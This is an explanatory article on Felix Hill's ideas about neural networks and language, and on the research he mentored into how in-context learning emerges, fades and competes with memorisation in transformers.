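# Felix Hill's influence on language model research informed by cognitive science

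## Who was Felix Hill, and what do his colleagues say they owe him?

Felix Hill (1984–2024) was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, who studied how machines and people learn language. He worked with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers called weights. He built them for practical tasks such as translation, but he also held that a network that has learned a language is evidence about what language is and how people learn it. In his last years, he and researchers he mentored worked on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn something new from the text a user gives it, without further training.

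According to a short biography in the slides of his 2020 lecture *Deep Learning for Language Understanding*, Felix Hill took undergraduate and master's degrees in pure mathematics at Oxford, then a PhD in computer science at Cambridge on unsupervised learning from text, which means learning from sentences that nobody has labelled. Anna Korhonen supervised him. In the notice for a 2017 talk, *Grounded language learning in simulated worlds*, Hill said he had also learned a lot from three other collaborators, Yoshua Bengio, Kyunghyun Cho and Jason Weston. He joined DeepMind in 2016 and worked there on abstract reasoning and on artificial agents that learn words by acting in simulated environments.

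### "Syntax isn't a thing"

In early summer 2014, Cho was a postdoctoral researcher under Bengio in Montreal, and Hill had just arrived there as a visiting student. Cho was trying to make a neural translation system handle long sentences. One of his attempts produced a network whose inner workings he could plot, and the plot showed a structure the network had found in a sentence. He was keen to show it to a linguist. Cho recalls in *Bye, Felix* (2024) that Hill looked at it and said, "Kyunghyun, syntax isn't a thing". Cho put the line on his slides and used it for several years to provoke audiences, which were often sceptical at the time.

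The remark sounds absurd, because syntax is the system by which words combine into phrases and sentences. Hill argued for it in May 2015, in a talk at the Cambridge Computer Laboratory. The full title of Hill's *Deep consequences* (2015) uses the more careful wording "syntax (as we know it)". He reasoned that a neural language model learns what words and phrases mean at the same time as it learns how to group and combine them, and that it learns both in order to do something people find easy. Human learners are in roughly the same position, so he thought researchers could study such models to infer the real principles of language, on a sounder empirical footing than other methods in the field allow. His evidence was that these models beat the established alternatives on tasks that are easy for people and had been hard for machines. One of his own examples was a recurrent network, which reads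 a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. He had applied it to general-knowledge questions, in work that used the dictionary to teach a network what phrases mean.

A model can outperform other models without working as people do, so better performance alone doesn't show that it works that way. Hill himself wrote only that the models "loosely" reflect the human situation, which differs in that a child does not start with a dictionary.

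He later took back part of the slogan. In *Why transformers are obviously good models of language*, Hill (2024) wrote that he had never thought people lack expectations about how words fit together. (He dated the remark to 2015, a year later than Cho does, and gave the correct citation for it as a personal communication from Cho.) He had objected to how researchers usually got syntactic analyses in 2015, which was by asking a small group of highly trained linguists to consult their intuitions. Hill saw a risk of bias because many of the annotators came from the same few universities, and he knew of almost no deployed language technology that worked better for using their analyses. He now defined syntax as the expectations and processing habits that people bring to a sentence, and he wanted researchers to infer them from language in use. This position is much milder than the slogan and closer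 to what many linguists could accept.

### Why he thought transformers suit language

By 2020, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had overtaken the recurrent network, and Hill's argument had become more detailed. In his lecture, he described four facts about language and matched each with parts of the transformer.

He began by claiming that words are not discrete symbols. "Face" can mean the front of a head, the dial of a clock, a person ("a few new faces in the office") or the act of confronting something. These senses overlap. A clock's face, like a person's, is the side that matters most and conveys information. A system that gave each sense a separate code would lose this overlap. A transformer stores a word as a long list of numbers, called a distributed representation, and two such lists can be similar in some respects and different in others.

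Then there is context, which has to settle the sense. Hill used the sentence "the beetle drove off", in which the verb tells the reader that the beetle is probably a car. The transformer handles this with self-attention. Call the list of numbers for "beetle" *e*. The network multiplies *e* by three learned tables of weights and gets three new lists, a query (*q* = *eW*<sub>q</sub>), a key (*k* = *eW*<sub>k</sub>) and a value (*v* = *eW*<sub>v</sub>). It does the same for the other words. It then compares the query for "beetle" with the key of every word in the sentence, and the four comparisons give four weightings, λ<sub>1</sub> to λ<sub>4</sub>. The new representation of "beetle" is the weighted mixture of all four values:

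*v′* = λ<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>*v*<sub>3</sub> + λ<sub>4</sub>*v*<sub>4</sub>

If "drove" gets a large λ, the representation of "beetle" moves towards things that drive. The network does this for every word at once, several times in parallel, with a different table each time. Each parallel copy is called a "head", and the network can use several heads to process several readings of the same sentence.

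His third point was that related words can be far apart in a sentence. In "The man who ate the pepper sneezed", the man sneezed, although "pepper" is next to the verb. Self-attention connects any two words directly, whatever the distance, and stacking layers lets the network build further connections on the first ones. Hill also gave the example "The cat who bit the dog barked", which has the same grammar, but where knowledge of cats and dogs inclines readers to think the dog barked.

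The last fact is that the way meanings combine depends on the meanings themselves. A typical pet is brown, white or black and a typical fish is silver or grey, but a pet fish is likely to be orange or another bright colour. A rule that only pools the properties of the two words can't produce that result. Hill again pointed to distributed representations here, and also to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. He thought they allowed "top-down" influence, in which a guess about the whole changes the reading of the parts.

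In the 2024 paper Hill explained how that might work, using an example from the linguist Adele Goldberg: "They sneezed the foam off the cappuccino". "Sneeze" does not normally take an object, but readers know the pattern in which somebody moves something off something, and they fit the verb into it. Linguists call this coercion. Hill argued that a transformer could do something similar, even though it passes information only upwards, from words to output. In his account, the lower layers can compute several hypotheses about the sentence, one for each head, and the skip connections deliver the original words to the higher layers, which can check which hypothesis fits them best. He admitted that the comparison with coercion is somewhat loose.

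Hill also asked why recurrent networks don't outperform models without their built-in bias towards neighbouring words, since most links in language are between neighbours. He thought these links were so common that almost any model would learn them, given enough text. Links between distant words are harder to learn because they are rare, and a bias towards neighbouring words makes them harder still. He concluded that when data is plentiful, researchers should perhaps judge a network's design by how well it handles rare phenomena.

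In both the lecture and the paper, Hill argued by matching properties of language to components that look suited to them. He did not remove the skip connections to test whether a network then handles "pet fish" less well, and engineers had a separate reason to use them, which is that they make deep networks easier to train. Transformers may also have succeeded partly because they suit the hardware and can take in more text. Hill called their success "circumstantial evidence" for certain theories of language, which seems about right, but he was less guarded by the end of the paper. There he wrote that if people are impressed by what language models do, then a line of psychologists and linguists including Eleanor Rosch, David Rumelhart, George Lakoff, Goldberg and James McClelland were right, and "very many influential others" were wrong. He did acknowledge that the models state falsehoods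 as confidently as truths, and that a chatbot will probably have forgotten by Monday that a user insulted it on Friday.

### Learning words by acting

Hill suspected that tying language more closely to a world in which things can be true or false would fix the first failing. This approach is called grounded language learning, which means learning what words mean by linking them to perception and action. It was his main subject at DeepMind, and it also addresses the complaint about the dictionary.

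The agent that Hill described in 2017 started with no knowledge of language or physics. It received instructions made of word-like symbols in a simulated three-dimensional world and had to use general-purpose learning methods to work out what they meant there. It learned concrete nouns and adjectives, then words for relations, then longer sequences in which the order mattered. It could apply a descriptive word to unfamiliar objects and interpret new combinations of words. It learned its first words slowly, then learned new ones faster as its vocabulary grew. Earlier systems of this kind had relied on linguistic and physical rules written by hand, an approach that was laborious and scaled badly. Hill hoped the new approach would scale to ordinary language, but this had not yet been shown.

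Young children can attach a new word to a new object after hearing the word once or twice, an ability psychologists call "fast-mapping". In *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2021) reported that neural networks could account for fast-mapping if they had a memory for particular episodes, an environment with both sights and words, and meta-learning, which is training across many small learning problems so that the network gets good at learning. Their agent had to explore to find out what the objects around it were called, and then use what it had learned.

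In a talk that March, *A Developmental Pathway to Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Hill explained how this work fit into a larger plan. According to one view of human development, abstract thought grows out of physical experience in concrete situations, driven by analogy and supported by language. Hill had agents that dealt with very concrete situations and, separately, some preliminary networks that made analogies in more abstract domains. He hoped to combine the two in one agent.

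### Two ways to learn

The fast and slow learning of the 2021 title correspond closely to a distinction on which the rest of Hill's late research depends.

In-weights learning is ordinary learning, in which training changes the network's weights and the knowledge stays in them. A language model relies on it to name the capital of France when the prompt contains only the question, much as an experienced driver stops at a red light without being reminded of the rule.

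In-context learning is when a language model uses information in its current input to do something new, without any change to its weights. If the host of a card game announces that sevens are wild tonight, the guests can play that way all evening without having practised the rule. Similarly, a user can give a language model two or three examples of an invented code and then ask for the next one. The model doesn't retain what it learned once that text is removed from its input.

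Often a model could get the same answer from its input or from its training, so an observer cannot tell which it used. To find out, an experimenter has to make the two give different answers, for instance by giving a familiar item a new label in the input and checking whether the model answers with the new label or the one it learned in training.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, define in-context learning as using inputs after training to adapt behaviour and solve tasks that training did not include. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026), in *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, needed a similar definition that would also work for people, since they gave the same task to 530 human participants and to transformers. They counted applying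 a rule to a new query as in-context learning, and recalling a past experience from memory as in-weights learning. Researchers can check whether a network's weights have changed but have no equivalent check for people, so for people the distinction has to rest on behaviour.

### What colleagues credit him with

The published tributes to Hill are few and consist mainly of Cho's post, a dedication in a research paper, an annotated list of his writings and a response from a reader who never met him.

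Cho wrote his post on 9 December 2024 and published it on 31 December. He writes as a friend, and credits Hill with companionship and provocation more than with any particular result. Besides the story about syntax, he recalls a paper the two wrote with Korhonen in 2016 on turning a sentence into a list of numbers without labelled data. An earlier system, SkipThought, had trained a network so that its internal state after one sentence would help it produce the next. Hill later explained that he and his colleagues disliked this approach because the result captured a sentence's surroundings but too little of its own meaning. They added dictionary definitions and images to capture more of that meaning. Hill thought the improvement was partial, and came to share a view he credited to the language researcher Ray Mooney, that nobody should expect to fit the whole meaning of a sentence into one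 such list.

Cho describes the paper's legacy as a fashion for gigantic tables of results that lasted three to five years. In early 2018 Hill noticed several conference papers with what he called "The Really Enormous Table", and he and Cho blamed themselves.

Singh and colleagues end their 2025 paper, which Hill co-authored, with a dedication "in loving memory" of him. They write that his mentorship, vision and enthusiasm "made this entire research program on in-context learning possible". They list the programme's papers as a 2022 study of training data led by Stephanie Chan, two papers led by Aaditya Singh in 2023 and 2024, and the 2025 paper itself. They add that his ideas "will resonate for many years to come", and that his effect on the lives of the people he mentored mattered even more.

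The dedication comes from the people who did the work with Hill, and it names the papers, though dedications are generous by nature and this one does not identify any particular idea or experiment as his. The order of authors is also consistent with the dedication. *Selected research*, Chan's list of her papers, gives Hill as last author of the 2022 study, the 2023 paper and a 2022 workshop paper on how transformers generalise from context and from weights. In machine learning, the last place usually goes to the senior researcher who guided the project. On the 2024 paper he is third of five, and Chan and Andrew Saxe share the senior place.

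The annotated list, which a researcher Hill mentored compiled anonymously after his death, gives more detail about how he taught. The compiler credits him with the practice of writing a paper's story at the very start, imagined results included, and letting it guide the experiments, though each new set of results may change it. Being willing to change the story matters because a researcher who grew too fond of the first version could go badly wrong. The compiler also recommends two of Hill's talks. In one, he attacks Noam Chomsky's approach to linguistics before arguing that neural networks can teach us about language. In the other, he ties the properties of the transformer one by one to properties of language, an argument the compiler thinks has had far too little attention.

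The list also includes "The bittersweet lesson", an essay that Hill wrote late in 2024 in response to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, had argued that the main lesson of seventy years of research is that general methods that exploit ever cheaper computation win in the end, by a large margin. In his view, building in human knowledge brings improvements sooner, but general methods overtake it as computation grows. Hill had reason to think about this argument. His agents of 2017 had no hand-written knowledge and learned by general methods, as Sutton would advise. Yet he had gone into the field partly to learn about people, and a method can win on computation alone without teaching anybody much about them.

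Elisa G. de Lope, who works on machine learning for physics and biomedical data, never met Hill, but she recalls reading some of his papers during her PhD and finding the research inspiring. Her *On the weight of AI* discusses his public essay "200Bn Weights of Responsibility". By her summary, he argued that competition, money and the scale of the models put AI researchers under relentless pressure and leave little room for the curiosity that brought them into science.

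## What did the group find about training data and in-context learning?

In 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 proved able to learn a task from a few examples in its input. This was odd because OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Researchers could already make neural networks learn from context, but they did so deliberately, by shuffling the labels in every training exercise so that memorising them didn't help. The four papers that Singh and colleagues name in their dedication to Hill examine where this ability comes from, and the later ones correct the earlier ones on some important points.

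### Data that resembles language

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested both the transformer design and the training text as possible sources of in-context learning. They started from some ways text differs from the datasets researchers usually prepare. Words are bursty, so "isotope" may be missing from a hundred documents and then appear ten times in one. Word frequencies follow a Zipfian distribution, with a few very common words and many rare ones. The meaning of a word also depends on its context.

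To vary these properties one at a time, they replaced text with Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by a numeric label, and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the model had to supply. Each character kept the same label throughout training. In a "bursty" sequence, the query's character appeared three times among the eight images. Another character also appeared three times, so that the model couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In the other sequences, the eight images were chosen at random.

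A model can solve a bursty sequence by finding the matching character and copying its label, or by remembering the label from training. Chan and colleagues therefore tested the two kinds of learning separately. For in-context learning, they showed the model four drawings of each of two characters it had never seen, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and then asked it to label one of those characters. They compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. For in-weights learning, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the query's character out of the context. The model had to choose among all the labels it had learned, usually 1,600, so guessing would be right about 0.06% of the time.

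As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, the models got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning. When 90% of sequences were bursty, increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 improved in-context learning, and increasing it to 12,800 improved it further. Neither burstiness nor a large number of characters was enough without the other. The group made the extra characters by rotating and flipping the originals. Some characters look the same when flipped, so one shape could have several labels, which may itself have improved in-context learning.

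They also gave each character several possible labels but kept its label constant within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings tends to keep one of them within a document. More labels per character led to more in-context learning. More variety among the drawings of a character did too, which surprised Chan and colleagues because it makes the task harder. The added variety apparently hurt memorising more than copying. Burstiness makes the context useful, while the other changes seem to work mostly by slowing memorisation.

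In all of these experiments, a model that was good at one kind of learning was poor at the other. Language models are good at both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others, according to the formula

*p*(*x*) ∝ 1/*x*<sup>α</sup>

where *x* is a character's rank, so the commonest has *x* = 1, and α sets the skew. At α = 0 all characters are equally common, and the model learned from context but memorised nothing. As the skew grew, it learned the ten commonest characters in its weights and lost in-context learning. At α = 1 it did well on both tests, although it never memorised the rare characters at any setting. Natural languages have an exponent of about 1. This is a striking match, but Chan and colleagues call it a coincidence, and they warn that the best value may depend on how the model is trained. There is also a catch in the scoring.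 When they let the α = 1 model answer with any label, and not only 0 or 1, it often chose one that was not in the context at all. It had both abilities but did not reliably use the right one.

The design of the network also mattered. Chan and colleagues ran the same training with recurrent networks, trying fifteen combinations of learning settings for each type and depth, and none did better than chance at in-context learning. The transformers were also at least as good at in-weights learning, so the recurrent networks' failure was not a side effect of memorising better. The twelve-layer transformer was larger, with about 831,000 weights compared with about 628,000 for the twelve-layer LSTM, the best-known recurrent design, but that gap seems unlikely to explain a complete failure. The result fits Hill's view that self-attention helps because it connects any two items directly, though the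 paper leaves the reason open.

Chan and colleagues also relate their findings to a theory of memory that co-author James McClelland helped develop. In that theory, the brain's cortex learns slowly from a lot of experience, as a network's weights do, while the hippocampus quickly stores recent events. They compare the hippocampus to the transformer's context. They also suggest that the uneven statistics of what infants see and hear might help them become fast learners, but did not test this.

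### In-context learning fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. They had noticed some models moving from in-context to in-weights learning before then, but mainly when many of the training sequences were not bursty. Non-bursty sequences contain nothing to copy, so a model has to memorise to keep improving.

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used a setting that strongly favoured in-context learning, with only bursty sequences, and trained for up to 50 million steps, a hundred times as long as the earlier runs. In-context learning rose to a peak and then faded. It had looked permanent before because the earlier runs ended before the peak. This was harder to explain than the earlier drift, because the answer was always in the context and the model could get every training sequence right by copying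 it. The sequences also rarely repeated, since training used at most about 1.6 billion of more than 10<sup>27</sup> possible ones, although the individual drawings recurred constantly.

The training loss, which measures a model's error on its training task, kept falling while in-context learning disappeared, so developers who watched only the loss would see nothing wrong. Singh and colleagues thought this could matter in practice because companies train small models for longer than would otherwise be efficient, to get good models that are cheap to run.

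Making the network deeper did not help, and an 18-layer model peaked lower than a 12-layer one. Most of the properties that had encouraged in-context learning in 2022 only delayed its disappearance. More characters raised the peak and made the decline gentler. More drawings per character also raised the peak at first, but made the decline steeper. A Zipfian skew with α = 1 greatly delayed the peak, and at α = 2 in-context learning never appeared. Language has both a large vocabulary and a Zipfian skew, which may be why nobody had reported this kind of fading in large language models.

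To get a little closer to language, Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with the lists of numbers that Meta's LLaMa models use to represent pieces of words. They grouped similar ones into classes, one of which consisted of "Britain", "England", "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Espagne". In-context learning was less dependable with these, and it did not emerge from one random starting point. Where it did emerge, it faded sooner than with the drawings. However, the model was still matching items to labels rather than reading sentences.

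They tested L2 regularisation as a remedy, which adds the squares of all the network's weights to the loss and so penalises large weights. At moderate strengths it kept in-context learning from fading, at least for as long as they trained. But it stopped in-weights learning, perhaps because storing 1,600 labels takes larger weights than a general procedure for copying. Above a strength of 0.0001 the fading returned. The only way they found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right moment.

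Singh and colleagues suspected that in-context learning fades because it competes with in-weights learning for space inside the network. Networks that represented each item with more numbers, and so had more room, lost less of their in-context learning. Penalising only the weights in the feed-forward layers, where earlier research had located stored facts, also reduced the fading, but penalising only those in the attention layers did not. The researchers guessed that in-weights learning eventually takes over because some attention always goes to the wrong items, so a match with the context is never quite perfect, while a memorised label can eventually be more exact.

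### What an induction head waits for

To find out how the fading works, the group first needed to know how in-context learning forms. The likely mechanism was the induction head, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues had linked to in-context learning in 2022. If the context is "X 0 Y 1" and the query is X, a "previous-token head" in the first layer adds information about the preceding token to each label's representation. The representation of 0 then includes the information that X came before it. In the second layer, the induction head matches the query X to this information and copies the 0 to the output.

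Induction heads tend to appear suddenly. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied this in a transformer with two attention-only layers, using a task with 50 characters and five labels. They shuffled the labels in every sequence so that memorising them was useless. The network first learned to choose one of the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Its accuracy stayed there for a long time, then rose quickly to 99.99%. The network also handled characters and pairs of labels that it had not seen, so it had learned a general method.

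The trained network had more induction heads than it needed. When Singh and colleagues removed every induction head except the strongest, accuracy was still about 98%. Removing only the strongest lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, so testing the heads by removing them one at a time would have made them all seem unimportant. In separate runs with a single second-layer head, the network still learned the task, but more slowly.

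To explain the delay, they borrowed an idea from optogenetics, a neuroscience technique for controlling the activity of particular cells. They used a method they call "clamping", in which they fixed one part of the network's activity, from the first step of training, at what a perfect version of that part would produce, and watched how the rest learned. In an ordinary run, all the parts seem to appear at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which one was delaying the others. If the sudden jump disappears when one part is already in place, that part was causing the delay.

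When the group built in perfect attention to the previous position, learning still showed a plateau and then a jump. When they built in everything the first layer does, the jump was much sharper, lasting about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. When they also built in the matching, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label to the output, the plateau vanished and the error fell smoothly. They concluded that three things have to come together: looking back and passing the information on, matching the query to it, and copying the label. Researchers had expected the first two but had mostly assumed that copying was easy.

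A small piece of mathematics shows why parts that learn smoothly by themselves can stall together. Let the lists of numbers *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the three parts and *A*, *B* and *C* for their correct values. The network tries to minimise

*L* = ½ Σ (*A*<sub>i</sub>*B*<sub>j</sub>*C*<sub>k</sub> − *a*<sub>i</sub>*b*<sub>j</sub>*c*<sub>k</sub>)²

with the sum running over every combination of entries. Only the product counts, so improving *a* achieves almost nothing while *b* and *c* are close to zero. If all the correct values are 1 and each part is at 0.1, the product is 0.001. Clamp *c* at its correct value and the product is 0.01. Clamp *b* as well and it is 0.1, and *a* can improve steadily.

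Clamping also showed that more characters slowed the matching but not the copying, and that more labels did the reverse. More characters had still encouraged in-context learning in the 2022 work, probably because the network there could also memorise, and more characters slowed memorising even more than matching. The 2024 task had no such competing strategy, which is also why this paper alone could not explain the fading.

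### Flipping the labels

In 2025, Singh and colleagues made it possible again for the network to memorize labels instead of learning them from context. They kept the two-layer network but trained it on 12,800 characters, each with 20 drawings and a fixed label. Each sequence had a query and two labelled images, one of which always showed the query's character. They then tested the network with sequences unlike those in training.

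Suppose X had the label 24 throughout training and Y had 25. The last two rows of this table use a third character, Z, with label 26.

| Sequence | Context | Query | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | X | Copying and remembering both give 24 |
| In-context test | X 0, Y 1 | X | Only copying from the context gives 0 |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24 | X | Copying gives 25, remembering gives 24 |
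| In-weights test | Y 25, Z 26 | X | Only pure memory gives 24 |
| Mixed test | Y 24, Z 26 | X | Memory gives 24, which is present but beside the wrong image |

In the Flip test, a network that follows the context outputs 25, and one that relies on what it learned in training outputs 24. The share of answers that follow the context, measured over many such sequences, shows which strategy dominates. This share rose early in training, then fell back through 50% to zero. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from following the context to relying on what it had learned in training.

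Even after very long training, the network got only 0.08% correct on the in-weights test, which contradicted the group's assumption that in-weights learning took over. On the mixed test, it reached 98.7% when scored on the two labels in the context. It had learned which label goes with each image, but could use this knowledge only when that label was in the context. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning, or CIWL. Models had shown a hint of it in 2023, when they did better on the in-weights test if the correct label appeared beside an unrelated image. The strategy makes sense for this training data, because the correct label was always in the context and the network never had to search all 12,800 labels.

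### Rivals that share parts

In-context learning and CIWL use nearly the same second layer. For in-context learning, the first layer attaches the preceding image to each label. For CIWL, the first-layer heads attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues think this turns the label into something like a typical picture of its character, though they could not confirm it directly. In both cases, the second layer finds the label whose attached information resembles the query and copies that label.

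They checked this by swapping layers between stages of training. After the initial plateau, a network from an earlier stage behaved much the same when given the second layer from the end of training. A later network went back to the earlier behaviour when given the first layer from an earlier stage. So the change from one strategy to the other takes place in the first layer.

The shared layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appears even though CIWL later replaces it. When Singh and colleagues trained a network on data that only in-context learning could solve, it got stuck on the plateau. When they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished with CIWL, it learned quickly. In-context learning was therefore easier to acquire when it was not the only strategy that worked. That second layer might have helped because its network had earlier used in-context learning,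 so they repeated the experiment with a network that had only ever learned CIWL. Its second layer still helped, but only if they took it after between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences. Before that it was too unformed, and afterwards it was probably too specialised. Once CIWL was complete, switching to the ordinary bursty data no longer produced in-context learning.

CIWL doesn't depend on in-context learning. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous token, in-context learning never appeared, but CIWL developed much as usual. They call the relation between the two "coopetition", meaning a mix of cooperation and competition.

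### The toy model and the exact copy

They expressed this in an extended version of the 2024 formula:

*L* = (‖*A*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *a*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + μ) × ‖*D*⊗*B*⊗*C* − *d*⊗*b*⊗*c*‖² + α‖*a*⊗*d*‖²

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one list is multiplied by every entry of the next, and ‖…‖² adds up the squares of the results. As before, capitals are the correct values. (This α has nothing to do with the Zipfian exponent.)

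- The first squared term is the error of in-context learning. Here *a* stands for the first layer's part in it, and *b* and *c* for the second layer.
- μ is a small handicap on in-context learning. Even when its error is zero, the bracket still equals μ.
- The second squared term is the error of CIWL. It has its own first-layer part, *d*, but uses the same *b* and *c*, and this is where the cooperation comes in.
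- The two errors are multiplied because the task needs only one good strategy. If μ is zero, perfecting either one makes the product zero. If μ is above zero, only CIWL can do it.
- The last term is the competition. It is zero only if *a* or *d* is zero, so the network pays for keeping both.

Singh and colleagues gave *a*, *b* and *c* 20 numbers each and *d* 160, which makes CIWL slower to learn, and set μ and α to 0.1. In the simulation, in-context learning develops first and brings *b* and *c* with it. Then *d* catches up, the handicap begins to matter, and *a* falls back to zero. The formula was built to produce this rise and fall, so this result is weak evidence. CIWL also got briefly worse in the simulation just as in-context learning was nearly complete, which is better evidence because the researchers then looked again at the real network's loss and found the same small setback, though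 they do not fully understand it.

The formula also suggested an experiment. If the handicap, μ, were zero, the faster strategy would win and stay. The 2023 guess about imperfect matches suggested what caused the handicap in the real network. The context had usually shown a different drawing of the query's character, so in-context learning had to match two different drawings, while CIWL compared the query with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues therefore made the matching image in the context an exact copy of the query, and in-context learning then lasted. Memorising was no easier than before, because each character still had 20 drawings across the whole dataset.

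In-context learning also showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer model like the one from 2023. This evidence is weaker because the ability fades much more slowly in the larger model, and even the ordinary run had not lost it completely by the end. In the small model, in-context learning emerged only with one particular way of encoding the order of the items. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to that model and used fewer drawings, in-context learning faded and then came back.

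None of the four papers trained a model on ordinary text, so it is uncertain how far the exact-copy result applies to language. A word that recurs in a document is usually spelled the same way each time, which is closer to an exact copy than to a second person's handwriting. But its meaning may change between uses, and by Hill's account of language, that would make the later use more like a different drawing than an exact copy.

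## How far did the idea spread, and has it held up?

The 2022 task was small enough for other researchers to rebuild, and the physicist Gautam Reddy built an even smaller version in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (2024). He replaced the drawings with random lists of numbers, and the 12-layer transformer with two single-head attention layers followed by a small classifier. As in 2022, more burstiness, more classes and more variation within a class all favoured in-context learning over in-weights learning. A Zipfian skew of α = 1 produced both kinds of learning, though the network again memorised only the most common classes.

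Reddy suggested that the network acquires the two kinds of learning each at its own speed, and that once either brings the error close to zero, too little error remains to drive the other. More classes slow down memorising, while more matching items in the context speed up in-context learning. At α = 1, the common classes appear often enough to memorise, and the many rare ones push the network towards a general rule.

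Reddy also studied the long delay before in-context learning appears. During that time the network learns to guess one of the labels in the context, which raises its accuracy from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. To test whether this guessing matters, he removed its benefit by using only eight labels and putting all eight in every context. Only two of six networks then learned to copy the right label, and the other four reached a worse solution. Learning to guess from the labels in the context therefore seems to help the network learn to copy the right one.

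The wait also depends on the data. *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) reports a formula for its length in a similar recall task:

*T* = 0.55 × *N*<sub>tokens</sub><sup>0.79</sup> × *N*<sub>pairs</sub><sup>2.25</sup>

Here *N*<sub>tokens</sub> is the size of the vocabulary and *N*<sub>pairs</sub> is the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the vocabulary makes the wait about 1.7 times as long, and doubling the number of pairs makes it nearly five times as long.

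Unlike in the group's experiments, in-context learning never faded in Reddy's simulations. He thought larger networks, like the 12-layer one in which Singh and colleagues saw the fading, might slowly memorise their training data. But the group later saw the same fading in a two-layer network, so size can't be the whole explanation. Reddy's standard setting also had very little variation within a class, which made the item in the context almost an exact copy of the query. Exact copies kept in-context learning from fading in the group's 2025 experiment, and near-copies may have done the same in Reddy's simulations.

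### Why one kind of learning wins

Bryan Chan, who is not the Stephanie Chan of the 2022 paper, worked with three researchers at Google DeepMind on a theory of when each kind of learning wins. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, thank Stephanie Chan for comments, so the work is not entirely independent of the group. They describe a learner with two predictors and a switch:

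*f* = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*

The predictor *g* uses only the query and what it learned in training. The predictor *h* copies labels from the context, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. The switch *s* selects whichever has the smaller error on that input.

Memory improves with practice. If an item has appeared *N* times in training and there are *C* possible labels, the avoidable part of *g*'s error is roughly

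((*C* − 1) / 2) × (log *N* / *N*)

With ten labels, this comes to about 0.21 after 100 appearances and 0.03 after 1,000. The error of *h* never reaches zero, because some weight always goes to the wrong items. With the settings that Bryan Chan and colleagues use to plot their bounds, its minimum is about 0.19 for a context like those of 2022, where three of the eight labels are correct. So the context is more accurate for a rare item, and memory becomes more accurate after somewhat more than 100 appearances. This would explain why rare items encourage in-context learning and why it fades. It also quantifies the group's 2023 guess about imperfect matches.

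In their experiments with a small transformer, in-context learning faded sooner for common classes than for rare ones, so for a while the network used memory for common classes and context for rare ones. When they made the items noisy enough, memory never became accurate and in-context learning lasted. They concluded that the key factor is how learnable the data is, and that its distribution matters because it affects learnability. This corrects the 2022 account, but it fits an earlier finding by Stephanie Chan's team that more variety among the drawings of a character has a similar effect to noise.

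The theory doesn't settle the case that puzzled Singh and colleagues in 2023, in which both strategies could in principle do equally well. The copying rule in the theory also doesn't use any remembered link between the query and a label, so it has no counterpart to CIWL, the mixed strategy the group found at the end of training.

Bryan Chan and colleagues also tested a language model, Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on eight facts about where people live, such as that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. Then they told it in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in an invented city, "Kjheergg", and asked where she lives. The original model always gave the city in the prompt, but the retrained one sometimes gave the memorised city. This shows that memorising can override the context in a language model. However, training repeatedly on eight facts is very different from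 ordinary training, so the result provides little evidence about whether in-context learning fades during ordinary training.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, asked why a network would learn a general strategy if memorising ends up more accurate on the training data. In one of their three tasks, the network predicts the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. Training uses a fixed set of urns, each with its own mix of colours. The network can memorise these urns and identify which one the balls are coming from, or it can count the colours drawn so far. Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns, but counting also works for new ones.

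Their answer comes from rational analysis, an approach in cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best available adaptation to the data, given limits on computation. Counting is simpler than memorising, which needs a longer list with every urn. This gives counting the advantage early in training, but as data accumulates, the lower error of memorising outweighs its complexity. A model of this trade-off, with three fitted numbers, predicted the transformers' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions that the researchers had not used to fit it.

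The model also predicted that doubling the number of tasks would more than double the time before memorising takes over. Wurgaft and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments. If it also holds for ordinary text, which contains an enormous variety of tasks, much of a language model's in-context learning might persist through any realistic amount of training.

### Evidence from real text

In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of in-context learning in the text used to train models. Ordinary writing rarely contains prompts with worked examples, but it often repeats a pattern. One passage mentions "mortality rates again in 2015" and, a little later, "infant mortality in 2013". The researchers call such pairs parallel structures. To find them, they trained a small language model for one step on earlier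 phrases and checked whether it then predicted a later phrase better.

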